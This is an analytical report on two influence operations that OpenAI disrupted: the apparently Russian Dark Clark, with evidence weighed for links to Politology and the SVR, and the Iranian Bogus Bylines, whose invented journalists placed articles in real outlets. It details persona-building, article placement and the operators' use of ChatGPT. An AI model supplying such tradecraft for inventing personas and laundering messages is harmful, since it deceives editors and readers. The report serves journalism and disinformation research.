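The main evidence that Dark Clark was behind the collar story and the graffiti is that its operators told their superior it was. But Bot Mutiny reports that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The story and the graffiti were both public, so an operator who needed a success to report could have read about either and claimed it.

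Lautman adds that both had previously been linked to Politology, the organisation with roots in Prigozhin's network. This makes it more likely that Russians were behind them, but it does not show that these operators were. The operators may have belonged to Politology or may have claimed its work as their own. OpenAI could not tell whether one organisation ran both operations.

As with the oath in Ecuador, the date of the status report would help. If the operators claimed the collar story before anyone had publicly tied it to Russia, they probably had inside knowledge. A record of payment to the people who painted the walls would be even better evidence.

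### The fact-checks and denials

Lupa Media's article appeared about seven months before OpenAI's report, and the Bolivian denial about five months before. Both are therefore independent evidence that the false claims were circulating, but the attribution to Dark Clark comes from OpenAI.

To illustrate the official denials that OpenAI cites, CyberScoop also links to an X post by Gilda Alcívar, the Ecuadorian education minister who denied that her ministry had ordered the loyalty oath. If the post is about the oath, OpenAI itself connected that episode to Dark Clark, and BlackSeaNews is not the only source for the attribution.

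CyberScoop treats the fact-checks and denials as signs that the stories had grown too big for the authorities to ignore. That is plausible for Bolivia, where a government facing protests had to reassure a city's residents about their water. It is less certain for the TikTok video, because fact-checkers often take up a claim after a few readers ask about it, or because it could do harm if it spread. One fact-check is therefore weak evidence that many people watched the video. For the collar story, Lautman cites neither a fact-check nor a denial from Milei's office.

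## Evidence on who ran Dark Clark

Commentators have made three claims about the people behind Dark Clark: that they worked from Russia, that they belonged to the influence organisation Politology, and that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) directed them. OpenAI cautiously endorsed only the first and left the second open. The claim about the SVR is based on other investigators' findings about Politology, so it applies to Dark Clark only if the operators belonged to that organisation.

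### Whether the operators were in Russia

The operators' Russian prompts and VPNs are stronger evidence together than separately that they were in Russia. A Russian speaker in Argentina could have logged in directly, but someone in Russia needed a VPN. In August 2026 OpenAI reported the same combination among the users who promoted the International Burke Institute, and concluded that those accounts "very likely originated in Russia". OpenAI can also see login times and account details, and may have relied on some it did not publish.

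OpenAI is probably right that most of the operators worked from Russia, since neither Antoniuk nor Lautman reports anything that points to another country. Some may have worked abroad and used a VPN to hide it. Politology, for example, keeps staff in Africa, and one of them gave an address in Madrid when he paid for ChatGPT. The operators' location doesn't show who employed them, because private political consultants also work in Russia, and not all of their clients are in the government.

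### From Prigozhin's businesses to Politology

Yevgeny Prigozhin was a St Petersburg businessman who founded the Wagner Group, a private army that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. He also financed the Internet Research Agency, whose employees posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 presidential election. Another part of his business, Africa Politology (now usually called Politology), sent political consultants abroad to help friendly governments and discredit their opponents. The US State Department sanctioned it in January 2023 for acting on Prigozhin's behalf, according to INPACT/AEOW's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026). INPACT is an investigative group that runs the project All Eyes on Wagner (AEOW).

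In June 2023 Prigozhin led a short mutiny in which Wagner fighters advanced towards Moscow. He died in a plane crash on August 23. Africanews' *Russian spy agency takes over Wagner operations in Africa* (2026) describes how state bodies then moved to take over different parts of his business. The defence ministry sought to replace Wagner's soldiers in Africa with its own Africa Corps, while the SVR reportedly took over the influence work. Politology is also known as La Compania because its employees call it "the Company".

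### The leaked documents

Much of what outsiders know about Politology since Prigozhin's death comes from a leak. An anonymous source sent 76 internal documents, 1,431 pages in Russian, to the editor of *The Continent*, a pan-African newspaper. *The Continent* shared them with Forbidden Stories, a Paris-based network of investigative journalists, and several partners. Peruchon and Layan (2026) published the first findings in *Propaganda Machine* on February 14.

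Three men who had worked for Prigozhin in Sudan held senior posts at Politology in 2024. Sergei Mashkevich managed projects worldwide, Sergei Klyukin headed the analysts, and Artem Gorny handled expenses and logistics. *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) named more than 60 of the organisation's agents, at least 17 of whom came from Prigozhin's old network. Politology had 98 people in May 2024. It budgeted about $7.3 million for the first ten months of that year and received nearly all of its money in cash.

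The consultants worked on more than 30 countries, most of them in Africa. They ran opinion polls, cultivated officials and paid journalists. In August 2024 alone they spent about $340,000 to place 516 articles, posts and videos. Before Namibia's election that year, they forged a letter in which a British member of parliament, Sarah Champion, appeared to tell the prime minister that London had secretly financed an opposition party. Britain's High Commissioner went on Namibian television to deny it, and INPACT/AEOW reports that the consultants celebrated the denial as a tangible result.

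Politology's largest known project in Latin America was in Bolivia. *Inside the Propaganda Unit Sent by Russia to Help the Bolivian President* (Álvarez Jurado, 2026) describes seven operatives who landed in La Paz on July 16, 2024, three weeks after a failed coup. President Luis Arce's rivals accused him of staging the coup, and the operatives came to restore his reputation and improve his chances of re-election. They claimed to have drafted speeches for him, planned smear campaigns against his rival Evo Morales, and promoted the idea that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was behind the coup. Arce did not stand again, Rodrigo Paz won the presidency in October 2025, and the operatives left by the end of the year.

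In Argentina, Politology mainly paid for press coverage. The Rio Times' *Leaked Documents Expose Russia’s Propaganda Network Across Latin America* puts the spending at roughly $280,000 for about 250 articles in more than 20 outlets. Politology also claimed responsibility for a banner opposing support for Ukraine, displayed at a football match in August 2024, which fits Odessa Journal's account of banners and graffiti in Buenos Aires.

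The journalists had good reasons to accept the documents as genuine. They compared the documents with public records and earlier investigations, and consulted European security sources. Ivan Klyszcz, who studies Russia's role in Africa at the International Centre for Defence and Security, found the language and formatting natural for a Russian organisation, but added the caveat "if confirmed authentic".

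However, genuine documents can contain false boasts. Peruchon and Layan found that Politology's staff took credit for other organisations' achievements and left out their own failures. For example, the staff suggested that their advice had led Arce to reshuffle his cabinet. The journalists could not verify this, since Bolivian civil society groups had also called for a reshuffle.

The most recent document in this leak is from November 2024, more than a year before the forgeries and school emails of 2026. The leak therefore helps show how Politology worked but cannot show whether it later ran Dark Clark.

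### OpenAI's signs of a connection

According to Lautman, OpenAI's case for a connection to Politology is that Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for the story about Milei's dogs and the graffiti in Buenos Aires, which others had already linked to Politology, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner.

Politology employees would naturally list their organisation's successes in reports to a superior. But these operators also claimed other people's work, and BlackSeaNews reports that they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents to pass off as their own. If that is right, they could have found the Milei stories the same way.

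An outsider who claimed credit for Politology's work would have taken a risk, because a well-informed superior might have known who really did it. The claims would therefore be better evidence if the superior, whom OpenAI could not identify, knew a lot about Russian operations in Argentina.

The questions about Politology and Wagner are also ambiguous. The operators may have wanted to know how much journalists had discovered about their employer. Politology's managers did care about this. INPACT/AEOW's *Breached* (2026) describes an internal memo of March 24, 2026, in which Politology's security team reviewed the recent articles and tried to work out who had supplied the information.

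People outside Politology also had reasons to ask. A rival contractor might have wanted to copy its methods, and a freelancer might have wondered who the client was. Anyone who followed Argentine or Bolivian politics for a living would probably have come across the name. Lautman does not quote the questions, so it is unclear whether they were requests for background, which anyone could have made, or suggested inside knowledge, for example by mentioning an unpublished project.

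The two signs may also have a single cause, since operators who read up on Politology to claim its successes would have left both in their ChatGPT history. OpenAI had reason to suspect a connection, but the signs do not make it much more likely that the operators worked for Politology than that they knew about it from the press.

### Other evidence for and against

Dark Clark resembles Politology in other ways. Both worked in Argentina and Bolivia. The false recording about La Paz's water targeted the government of Rodrigo Paz, whose election had left Politology without a friendly president to advise. Politology's forged letter in Namibia provoked an official denial, as some of Dark Clark's fakes later did.

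India is a more unusual link. INPACT/AEOW obtained a second leak of hundreds of more recent documents and concluded from it that Politology had begun to target Europe, the Middle East and India. The expansion to India could help explain why a Russian group would pay for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The expansion to Europe would also fit the Polish side of the hoax in Peru's schools.

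None of these similarities is unique to Politology. Other Russian operators forge letters, as those behind Secondary Infektion did for years, and many organisations in Moscow are interested in India. The similarities make Politology a reasonable suspect but don't rule out the others.

Politology's security rules count slightly against the connection. In memos from March and May 2026, its managers restricted access to AI systems, told staff to remove identifying details from anything they submitted, and decided to run models on the organisation's own hardware. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports, including some on events in Peru in May, and asked about Politology by name, which careful employees would not have done. But people often ignore security rules, and managers may have written these because staff were already careless.

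The newer leak could provide much better evidence. A line in Politology's budget for the Social Research Center's salaries would link the two operations. So would an internal message that mentioned Mia Clark before OpenAI published the name.

### The invoices for ChatGPT and Claude

At least one member of Politology used American AI services in 2026. In July, INPACT/AEOW's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) presented two invoices from April and May for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, each for a little over €20. The billing address was a residential building in central Madrid with flats for rent to tourists.

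The investigators traced the email addresses on the invoices to Artur Tevosyan, Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. One invoice had the name David Denis instead of Tevosyan's. A man of that name worked at the French embassy in Bangui, the country's capital, until January 2026, and media outlets affiliated with Politology began a smear campaign against him in March.

INPACT/AEOW passed the information to OpenAI, which linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts and suspended them. An OpenAI representative said the users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic and done open-source research. Anthropic said it was investigating the Claude account.

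The invoices indicate that one of Politology's coordinators had subscriptions to the two services, but not whether he paid for them himself. They therefore do not establish Lautman's claim that Politology had been paying for them.

They also do not tie Politology to Dark Clark. The work OpenAI described concerned a different continent, and Lautman notes that the investigation did not establish any connection between the accounts. OpenAI had the data from both groups, so it was well placed to look for one, but neither Lautman nor Antoniuk reports that it found a shared email address, payment card or document.

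Judging by the invoices, Tevosyan trusted an American company with his prompts. If INPACT/AEOW is right about him and his employer, this answers one possible objection to the Politology theory, which is that people who work for Russian intelligence would never do so.

### The SVR's reported control of Politology

Politology and the SVR were already cooperating when Prigozhin died. In a strategy paper apparently written in August 2023, Politology's staff asked the SVR for information about French and American plans in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara. The best evidence for the stronger claim that the SVR controlled Politology concerns money.

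Layan and colleagues report that the SVR arranged a meeting with Mashkevich on December 15, 2023, to create a secret channel for financing Politology. They consulted a preparatory document that was not part of the original leak. In it, Politology answers questions from someone affiliated with the SVR, who asked which bank would handle the money and how Politology could spend it without making Russian regulators suspicious.

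Five days after the meeting, two Russian companies, Intertechtrade and Inter, signed a contract. As Layan and colleagues reconstruct the scheme, the SVR would send money to Intertechtrade, which would pass it to Inter in amounts small enough to escape notice. They think Intertechtrade's director is probably fictitious. The only traces of him in Russian government databases were a passport issued in 2020 and a telephone number registered in 2023.

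Layan and colleagues also name two men who connect the SVR with Politology. Dmitry Faddeev, a general and former first deputy to the SVR's director, sets Politology's main priorities. Ilya Savelyev, an SVR officer, stays in regular contact with its managers. Savelyev was Russia's consul in Mumbai in 2015 and now directs a centre that studies African and BRICS countries. No published evidence links him to the Social Research Center, though his background would suit overseeing research on India and Latin America.

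The preparatory document is strong evidence if it is genuine, because it shows the SVR and Politology planning how to hide payments between them. The contract is weaker by itself, since the journalists had to infer the SVR's part in it. Less than a week earlier, Peruchon and Layan had written that a financial link was difficult to establish because Politology handled part of its budget in cash. The date of the takeover depends partly on unnamed European security sources, whose reliability readers cannot judge.

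INPACT/AEOW's first article described Politology as fully absorbed into the SVR and carrying out its orders. INPACT/AEOW's *Anatomy of deception* (2026), published six days later, used the looser phrase "in concert with the SVR". Based on the evidence, the SVR likely has substantial influence over Politology and probably controls it, but the exact chain of command is less certain.

Even proof of that control would not show that the SVR ordered Dark Clark. If the operators worked for Politology, their manager could have answered to the SVR, but they could also have taken private work on the side. If they worked for someone else, the meeting and the contract are irrelevant to them.

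### Press accounts and the Russian response

Some press accounts have presented these possibilities as facts. BlackSeaNews reports that researchers found Politology ran the campaign, but OpenAI never made that finding. The summary of Alexander Dubrovsky's *"Темная Кларк" Кремля* (2026), an article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Russian service, states that Russian special services created a fictional spy. OpenAI did not identify the operators as intelligence officers, and Mia Clark posed as the head of a research group, not a spy. According to the headline on Johnson's article, Iran and Russia used AI journalists and think tanks, which readers could take to mean that the two governments did so. Lautman's headline is more accurate because it refers to "possible links" to Prigozhin's network.

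Forbidden Stories asked for comment from the SVR and the people its journalists had named as Politology members, but none replied. Antoniuk and Lautman report no Russian response to OpenAI's findings about Dark Clark.

In the security memo of March 2026, Politology's security team privately blamed the articles on "a single team or intelligence service" from Ukraine, France or the United States. The team also wrote that the leaked information had led to accusations in Argentina, Angola and the Dominican Republic. In June 2025, for example, Argentina's presidential spokesman, Manuel Adorni, accused two Politology representatives, Lev Andriashvili and his wife Irina Yakovenko, of leading a network of agents for Russia.

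If the memo is genuine, it is good evidence that the first leak was genuine too, because the security team treated that leak as a breach to repair. But the memo also raises the possibility that the Argentine government and the journalists relied on the same stolen files, which would make their agreement about Politology weaker confirmation than it seems. If an intelligence service supplied the files, it could have chosen which ones to release.

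## Seven invented journalists and how their articles were placed

The operators of Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation, invented their writers and supplied the articles themselves, whereas Dark Clark's operators hired real researchers to work for an invented director. The seven invented writers were Ericka Feusier, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ervin B. Hoskins, Alice Johnson, Noah Lamington and Jenny Williams.

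### The personas and their accounts

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes the seven as supposed Western freelancers or commentators interested in international affairs, human rights and conflict. Most claimed to be American, while Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand. Hoskins posed as an American freelance writer and anti-war activist, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). Freelancing was a convenient cover because a freelancer has no newsroom for an editor to call.

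Several of the personas also had social media profiles. Harrison appeared on Medium, X and Facebook, and Hoskins on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The operators asked ChatGPT to write Harrison's professional biography. InternetUA's *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Washington Post investigation, reports that OpenAI's verification tool identified Hoskins's author photograph as made with OpenAI's own image software. A newly generated face avoids the risk of using a stolen photograph, which an image search may trace to the real person.

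Mina points out that an editor who looked up one of these names could have found earlier articles, a biography and several profiles that seemed to confirm one another, although the same operators had produced all of them.

The profiles also helped expose the operation, because the Hoskins persona's Instagram and X accounts carried location data from Iran and West Asia. Both platforms show such details to ordinary users, so an editor who checked might have noticed that this American writer seemed to be in the Middle East. A VPN can falsify a location, but an American has little reason to appear to be in Iran. Greyman-Kennard (2026), in the Jerusalem Post article *Iran spread anti-Israel, US disinformation to global media through fake journalists*, reports such data for several of the personas, whereas an AFP report in The Straits Times gives it only for Hoskins.

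### Meta's action in March 2026

Harrison's name had attracted attention before OpenAI published its report. *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), an article on the German-language site Iran Journal, dates this to March 2026, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, acted against an Iranian influence campaign. Meta published a threat report on March 11, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a chapter on "coordinated inauthentic behavior", Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together to mislead people about who runs them.

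The campaign was probably the Iranian network that The Record describes in its coverage of Meta's findings. The operators started on X in 2024 and expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Meta disrupted the network late that year, after noticing coordinated behaviour and links to Iranian operations it already knew about. It removed about 300 accounts and pages from Facebook and Instagram. About 41,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram personas, but few real users engaged with them.

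The dates fit Bogus Bylines, whose first known article appeared in July 2025. If Harrison belonged to this network, the invented journalists may have been part of a larger and older Iranian effort, and Meta's evidence might be more useful for identifying the people in charge than anything in the ChatGPT accounts. But Iran Journal mentions the connection in only two sentences and does not specify whether Meta had removed a Harrison account or had merely come across the name.

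Meta's action did not end the use of invented journalists. Mina reports that Meta did not remove Hoskins's Instagram account until August 2026. The March disclosure was also unlikely to reach the opinion editors at small political websites who most needed it, since they have little reason to read a social media company's threat reports.

### From draft to publication

The operators gave ChatGPT an article already drafted in English and asked it to polish the text and assess it against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. Such guidelines commonly set a maximum length and ask for a short author biography, and a busy editor can reject a piece that ignores them. After ChatGPT suggested revisions, the operators asked for a covering email to the editor.

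It is less clear who wrote the first drafts. i24NEWS and Mina describe operators who improved existing English articles, while InternetUA calls the articles AI-generated. The operators may have written the drafts in English, translated them from Persian or generated them with another company's model. Iran Journal reports that the finished texts were in both Persian and English, which makes translation at some stage plausible.

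The operators then had to send the email and persuade the editor. i24NEWS and Iran Journal don't report how many pitches editors rejected or ignored, so the share of pitches that led to the almost 100 published articles is unknown.

Not every article had to persuade an editor at the outlet where it appeared. Users of Daily Kos's community section can publish without prior review, and one Hoskins column reached a weekly newspaper in Florida through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. Bot Mutiny describes almost 100 articles "published or syndicated" under the seven names, so the number of different texts may be lower. One Gonzalez article, for example, ran in both LA Progressive and CounterPunch.

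Some outlets shared the articles on their social media accounts. Greyman-Kennard reports that one outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, more than 544,000 on Instagram and about 355,000 on X in August 2026. The operators could not have built such an audience with Hoskins's profiles. These figures do not measure readership, because only a minority of a page's followers see a given post, and fewer open the article.

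Each published article also made the next pitch easier, because editors take less of a chance on a writer who can list previous work in the covering email. With seven names, the operators could place many articles at one outlet without any one contributor standing out. Middle East Monitor, for example, published at least 21 articles under four of the names.

OpenAI compared the seven to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a Russian campaign that came to light in 2017. Donovan, too, posed as a freelancer and emailed articles to small political websites. CounterPunch, one of the sites that published her, later found that she had plagiarised several articles. Plagiarism is risky for a persona because anyone who searches for a sentence may find the original. Operators who can polish their own drafts with ChatGPT have less need to copy, although this does not prove that all the Iranian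 articles were original.

### The timeline

The first article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, a few weeks after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Publication sped up in March 2026, after a new war broke out between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other. The latest article appeared in October 2026.

The operators were therefore publishing for about eight months before the increase, which gave them time to establish some of the names before the war created demand for commentary on Iran. They may have planned this, but a simpler explanation for the increase is that editors wanted more articles about the war once it started, and whoever was behind the operation had more reason to influence opinion about it.

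Articles kept appearing after the bans. Iran Journal reports that OpenAI had blocked all the accounts by August 2026, but the Florida newspaper ran Hoskins's column in September, and at least one more article by a persona appeared in October. Editors may have accepted these pieces before the bans and published them later. The operators may also have continued without ChatGPT or switched to another model.

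### What the articles argued

Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and many emphasized the war's cost to Americans. In the Florida column, Hoskins warned that Americans would still be paying for the war after the fighting ended. A reader who disliked the Iranian government could accept this argument, and so could an editor in a conservative county.

Other articles questioned the motives or moral standing of the governments fighting Iran. *Iranian campaign planted fake articles in real U.S. publications using ChatGPT* (Mark, 2026) mentions one titled "The Iran War and the Collapse of Western Moral Credibility". Another discussed whether the Gulf business ties of Jared Kushner, President Donald Trump's son-in-law, had influenced America's policy on Iran. Its title was a question about whether private interests were taking over that policy. The Gonzalez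 article in LA Progressive and CounterPunch alleged that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had pushed Trump into the war.

The personas also wrote about subjects less closely tied to the war. Lamington analysed the dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men into the Israeli army and the threat it posed to Netanyahu's government. Feusier apparently wrote at length about insecurity in Iraq and unemployment in the United States. Such articles may have helped the personas pass as real freelancers, who rarely stick to one topic. Greyman-Kennard, however, thought Lamington's article was meant to portray Israel as politically insecure.

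i24NEWS found the arguments often nuanced and not uniformly hostile to Israel. In an article about France's decision to bar Itamar Ben Gvir, Israel's far-right national security minister, Hoskins criticised both the minister and Washington's response but expressed support for Israel's security. An editor wary of propaganda would have found it harder to object to this than to a one-sided attack. The operators may have included the qualification for that reason, or ChatGPT may have introduced it while polishing the draft.

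### False names and arguable opinions

The headlines of Greyman-Kennard's article and Stauffer's *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Operation Using AI to Impersonate Journalists, Spread Disinformation* (2026) both call the material disinformation, which usually means deliberate falsehood. The term fits the invented journalists better than their articles. Hoskins did not exist and his biography was entirely false, but i24NEWS, which describes several of the articles in some detail, does not identify a false factual claim in any of them.

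Much of the content was opinion that a genuine writer could have defended. Kushner's investment firm has taken $2 billion from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and it is legitimate to ask whether such ties affect American policy. The claim that Netanyahu pushed Trump into war is harder to judge because it depends on what happened in private conversations and on how one interprets both men's motives. The same Gonzalez article accused Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, of helping to create the impression that Iranians welcomed the attacks. Researchers could test that accusation against the channel's coverage.

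Mina argues that the operation misled readers about who was making the claims, and not necessarily about the claims themselves. A dishonest author doesn't make an argument's logic any worse, but readers of an opinion column also trust the writer to choose the relevant facts fairly and not to hide a stake in the outcome. When an American peace activist warns that a war is hurting Americans, readers are likely to take it as concern for his own country. They would treat the same warning differently if they knew it came from operators in the country the United States was fighting.

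Because the articles appeared under seven names, a reader who came across similar criticisms by Hoskins, Gonzalez and Harrison might also have concluded that several independent observers had reached the same view. Stauffer quotes OpenAI's more exact description of the purpose, "to launder geopolitical, conflict-related messaging into their target audiences". Laundering a message in this sense means hiding where it came from, and the message itself may still be true.

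### The comments in English and Persian

The operators used the same ChatGPT accounts to generate short social media comments in English and Persian, which OpenAI treated separately from the planted articles. The comments took much less work than the articles, and the operators produced them in batches, often only minutes apart. According to i24NEWS, the comments presented Israel as an unreliable ally and Iran as a victim standing up to an aggressive United States. A smaller share dealt with American domestic politics, and some promoted the planted articles.

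Many of the Persian comments targeted Iran International, which broadcasts from Britain and which Iran's intelligence minister called a terrorist organisation in 2022. Iran Journal counts more than two dozen batches of hostile replies to the channel's posts. These replies could reach Iranians at home and abroad who followed the channel, a different audience from the readers of an American political website. Gonzalez's article attacked the same broadcaster in English, so the operation's articles and comments sometimes had the same aim.

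Hardly anyone responded to the comments. Most received only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts, so OpenAI rated the commenting two categories below the articles on the Breakout Scale. Some people may have read the comments without reacting, especially under popular posts, but nothing suggests that the comments started conversations or that other users shared them.

ChatGPT could write a fluent comment as easily as it could polish an article, but only the articles appeared under an outlet's name, and the outlets sometimes promoted them. This difference supports Nimmo's argument about distribution.

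### Who was behind Bogus Bylines

OpenAI concluded that the activity "appeared consistent with a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", but could not identify the actor. NPR and Iran Journal report this conclusion without OpenAI's reasons, so readers can only infer them from what the operators did.

The range of work is one likely reason. The same group wrote long articles for Western editors, invented biographies and produced batches of Persian insults, much as a marketing agency offers several services to one client. The operators also used ChatGPT to prepare figures on their own performance, which a contractor would need to justify its fee. Neither sign is decisive, because a government propaganda office could do all of this with its own employees, who would also have to report to someone. Dark Clark's operators wrote regular reports for a superior, yet OpenAI did not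 describe them as a business. A contract, an invoice or similar work by the same accounts for an unrelated client would be much better evidence.

The evidence that the operators were in Iran is stronger. They wrote in Persian, concealed their locations and attacked a broadcaster that the Iranian government detests, and Instagram placed one of their personas in the country. If Harrison belonged to the network Meta removed, that network's links to earlier Iranian operations are further evidence of this.

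If a company ran the operation, it would still have had a client, possibly the Iranian government. In 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned an Iranian company, Emennet Pasargad, for trying to influence the 2020 US presidential election. Hiring a company makes a government's role harder to establish, because investigators who identify the company must still find out who paid it. But the client could also have been a politician, a religious foundation or a wealthy supporter of the government, and no published evidence makes any of these possibilities more likely than the others.

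OpenAI has named companies when it had the evidence. Its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, attributed one of them to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. OpenAI therefore probably named no one here because it lacked evidence. An operator with a VPN and an ordinary ChatGPT account does not have to reveal an employer, and the text of an article about Kushner would not reveal one either. OpenAI passed its information to the authorities, who can demand payment and email records that OpenAI cannot.

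Some press accounts went further than OpenAI did. Greyman-Kennard's article opens by stating that Iran used artificial intelligence to create the journalists, and the AFP report in The Straits Times presents the case as an example of what "state actors" can do. Both may turn out to be right, but OpenAI found that the accounts originated in Iran, which does not establish that the Iranian state was behind them.

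Mina is more careful on this point. He discusses Bogus Bylines alongside several Iran-related operations that Anthropic exposed in September 2026. In one of them, an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist, told it to imitate his writing, and used the results in conversations with people who did not know they were talking to an impersonator. Some of the groups Anthropic described had ties to the state or its security services. Mina notes that different actors were responsible and that there is no evidence of a single operation, so those ties cannot be used to infer what OpenAI does not know about the people who invented Hoskins.

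## The outlets that published the articles and what reporters found

Reporters and editors have named 11 outlets that appear to have carried articles under the seven invented names. Four of the outlets have described how the articles reached them or what they did afterwards.

### How many outlets were involved

OpenAI's report gave the number as "roughly a dozen", in a passage that Al-Monitor quotes. Radio Farda, the Persian-language service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), reported this as 12, and Mina reported it as "more than a dozen".

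The Washington Post's figure is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's "roughly a dozen". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises Post stories, and InternetUA's version of the Post investigation both give at least 20 outlets and attribute the number to OpenAI. The company may have given the Post a newer count, or the Post may have included every site that republished a syndicated article. OpenAI's figure is safer because it comes from the company's own text, but the true total could well be higher. Newsroom America also wrongly places all the outlets in the United States, although Middle East Monitor is British.

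In the passage Al-Monitor quotes, OpenAI describes the outlets only as small to medium-sized and generally focused on international affairs, geopolitics and the Middle East. Reporters found at least some of the outlets' names by searching for the bylines. Greyman-Kennard, for example, identified five outlets that the other press accounts do not mention.

| Outlet | Invented bylines | Route to publication |
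|---|---|---|
| Port St. Joe Star | Hoskins | Supplied by PeaceVoice |
| Daily Kos | Hoskins | Posted in the open community section |
| Middle East Monitor | Hoskins, Harrison, Williams, Johnson | Not reported |
| Antiwar.com | Two of the seven, not named | Submitted to the site |
| CounterPunch | Gonzalez | Not reported |
| LA Progressive | Gonzalez | Not reported |
| News Register | Gonzalez | Not reported |
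| International Policy Digest | Lamington | Not reported |
| Eurasia Review, Common Dreams and IA Forum | Feusier | Not reported |

The eleven outlets named so far are close to OpenAI's count of "roughly a dozen". Either reporters have found almost every outlet OpenAI counted, or there were more outlets than that phrase suggests.

### The Port St. Joe Star and PeaceVoice

The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Gulf County, Florida (population about 15,000), published Hoskins's column on the cost of the Iran war on September 22, 2026. It was an unusual outlet for an Iranian influence operation, and the Post asked the publisher, David Adlerstein, how the column got into the paper.

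Adlerstein replied that PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon, had offered him the column. He usually turned down its columns because his readers are conservative. He made an exception for this one because he found it thought-provoking and it did not harshly attack President Trump, which many of his readers would have disliked. He had a long relationship with PeaceVoice, so he saw no need to check where the column came from or who Hoskins was.

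So Adlerstein judged the column's argument but not its author, and his judgement of the argument was reasonable. *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, an RFE/RL article by Langmoen and Frud Bezhan about one of the personas, describes the operation as pushing anti-American narratives. An editor watching for such narratives would probably have let this column through, since it warned Americans about how the war would hurt them.

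PeaceVoice told the Post that it had been unaware of the deception, so it evidently had not established who Hoskins was either. It was better placed to check than the Star, because an organisation that accepts a column from a writer can ask for a telephone call before passing it on, whereas Adlerstein received a finished text from a supplier he knew. Neither InternetUA nor Mina describes what PeaceVoice normally asks of new contributors.

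If Adlerstein had searched for Hoskins's name, he would have found articles in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. Their politics might have put him off, but they would also have suggested that Hoskins was a working writer. He would not have found the Instagram account that showed a location in Iran, because Meta had removed it in August. The author photograph was a better clue, because he could in principle have checked it with OpenAI's online verification tool. But the publisher of a small weekly can hardly be blamed for not testing the portrait of a columnist sent by a familiar supplier.

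After OpenAI contacted PeaceVoice's founding director, Tom Hastings, the organisation tightened its existing ban on AI-generated work. The ban addresses only part of the problem, because an operator could comply with it by writing an article himself and signing it "Ervin B. Hoskins". An honest contributor who used ChatGPT to correct her English might also break it. InternetUA reports no new identity check at PeaceVoice and no removal or correction by the Star.

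### Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor

Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor together have more than three million Facebook followers, a far larger potential audience than the Star's. The Hoskins persona appeared on both sites, which publish in very different ways.

Anyone can post in Daily Kos's community section, so no editor accepted Hoskins's articles there, and calling them placements in an established outlet overstates what the operators achieved. The operators broke the section's rules, which, as NPR notes, prohibit "Pretending to be someone you're not", but Daily Kos can enforce that rule only once somebody notices the pretence. It could have checked where the account logged in from, but the operators used VPNs, which can hide a user's location.

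Daily Kos told the Post that it had removed the posts and was reviewing its procedures. Its founder, Markos Moulitsas, was more concerned about the effect on the site's users. He wrote that members already accuse one another of being bots or running fake accounts simply because they disagree, and that the discovery of a real fake would make this worse. This harm begins when the fake is exposed, even if Hoskins persuaded no one. Publicity about an influence operation can therefore add to the suspicion, though keeping quiet would have left the articles in place.

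Middle East Monitor, which presents itself as a supporter of the Palestinian cause, published at least 21 articles under four of the names, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR. That is about a fifth of the articles OpenAI found, and more than reporters have attributed to any other outlet. Middle East Monitor did not answer NPR's request for comment but told the Post that it had removed the articles and was reviewing its procedures. It has not explained how it received the articles or whether an editor ever spoke to any of the four writers.

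Middle East Monitor published so many of the articles that, if the operators pitched by email, its editors had messages and documents from four supposedly unrelated people. They could have compared these for shared phrasing or traces left in the files, an opportunity the Star never had, but they had little reason to. The site's readers expected criticism of the war and of Israeli policy, and editors tend to ask fewer questions about a competent article that suits their publication.

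### How Antiwar.com became suspicious

Antiwar.com, an American site that has opposed US military interventions since 1995, noticed something wrong before OpenAI contacted it. *Antiwar.com’s Fight To Keep the Scourge of AI-Generated Articles Off Our Site*, by Anzalone and Eric Garris (2026), is the most detailed account from any affected outlet.

The site accepts submissions from anyone, as long as the articles meet its standards for length, grammar and quality and their arguments fit its editorial position. The suspect articles began arriving in the spring of 2026, and the site published some of them. The staff tried AI-detection programs after someone alerted them to articles by two authors. The programs produced too many false alarms, particularly for the logical, grammatically clean articles the site wanted, so the staff used a high score only as a reason to contact the author. Some authors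 refused to speak on the telephone.

In July, a submission under one author's name arrived from another author's email address. This was much stronger evidence than any judgement about prose style, since independent freelancers do not normally share an email account. The staff then asked ChatGPT to examine a year of the site's opinion articles and uploaded the original Word files so that it could compare their metadata, which can include who created a file and when.

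The review identified two groups of authors. Cluster A was the two authors the site had already identified, and Cluster B was at least three more whose files had strikingly similar metadata. The staff found no link between the clusters. When OpenAI's investigators wrote to Antiwar.com in early November, both Cluster A authors turned out to be among the seven personas OpenAI had identified. None of the other five had submitted anything to the site.

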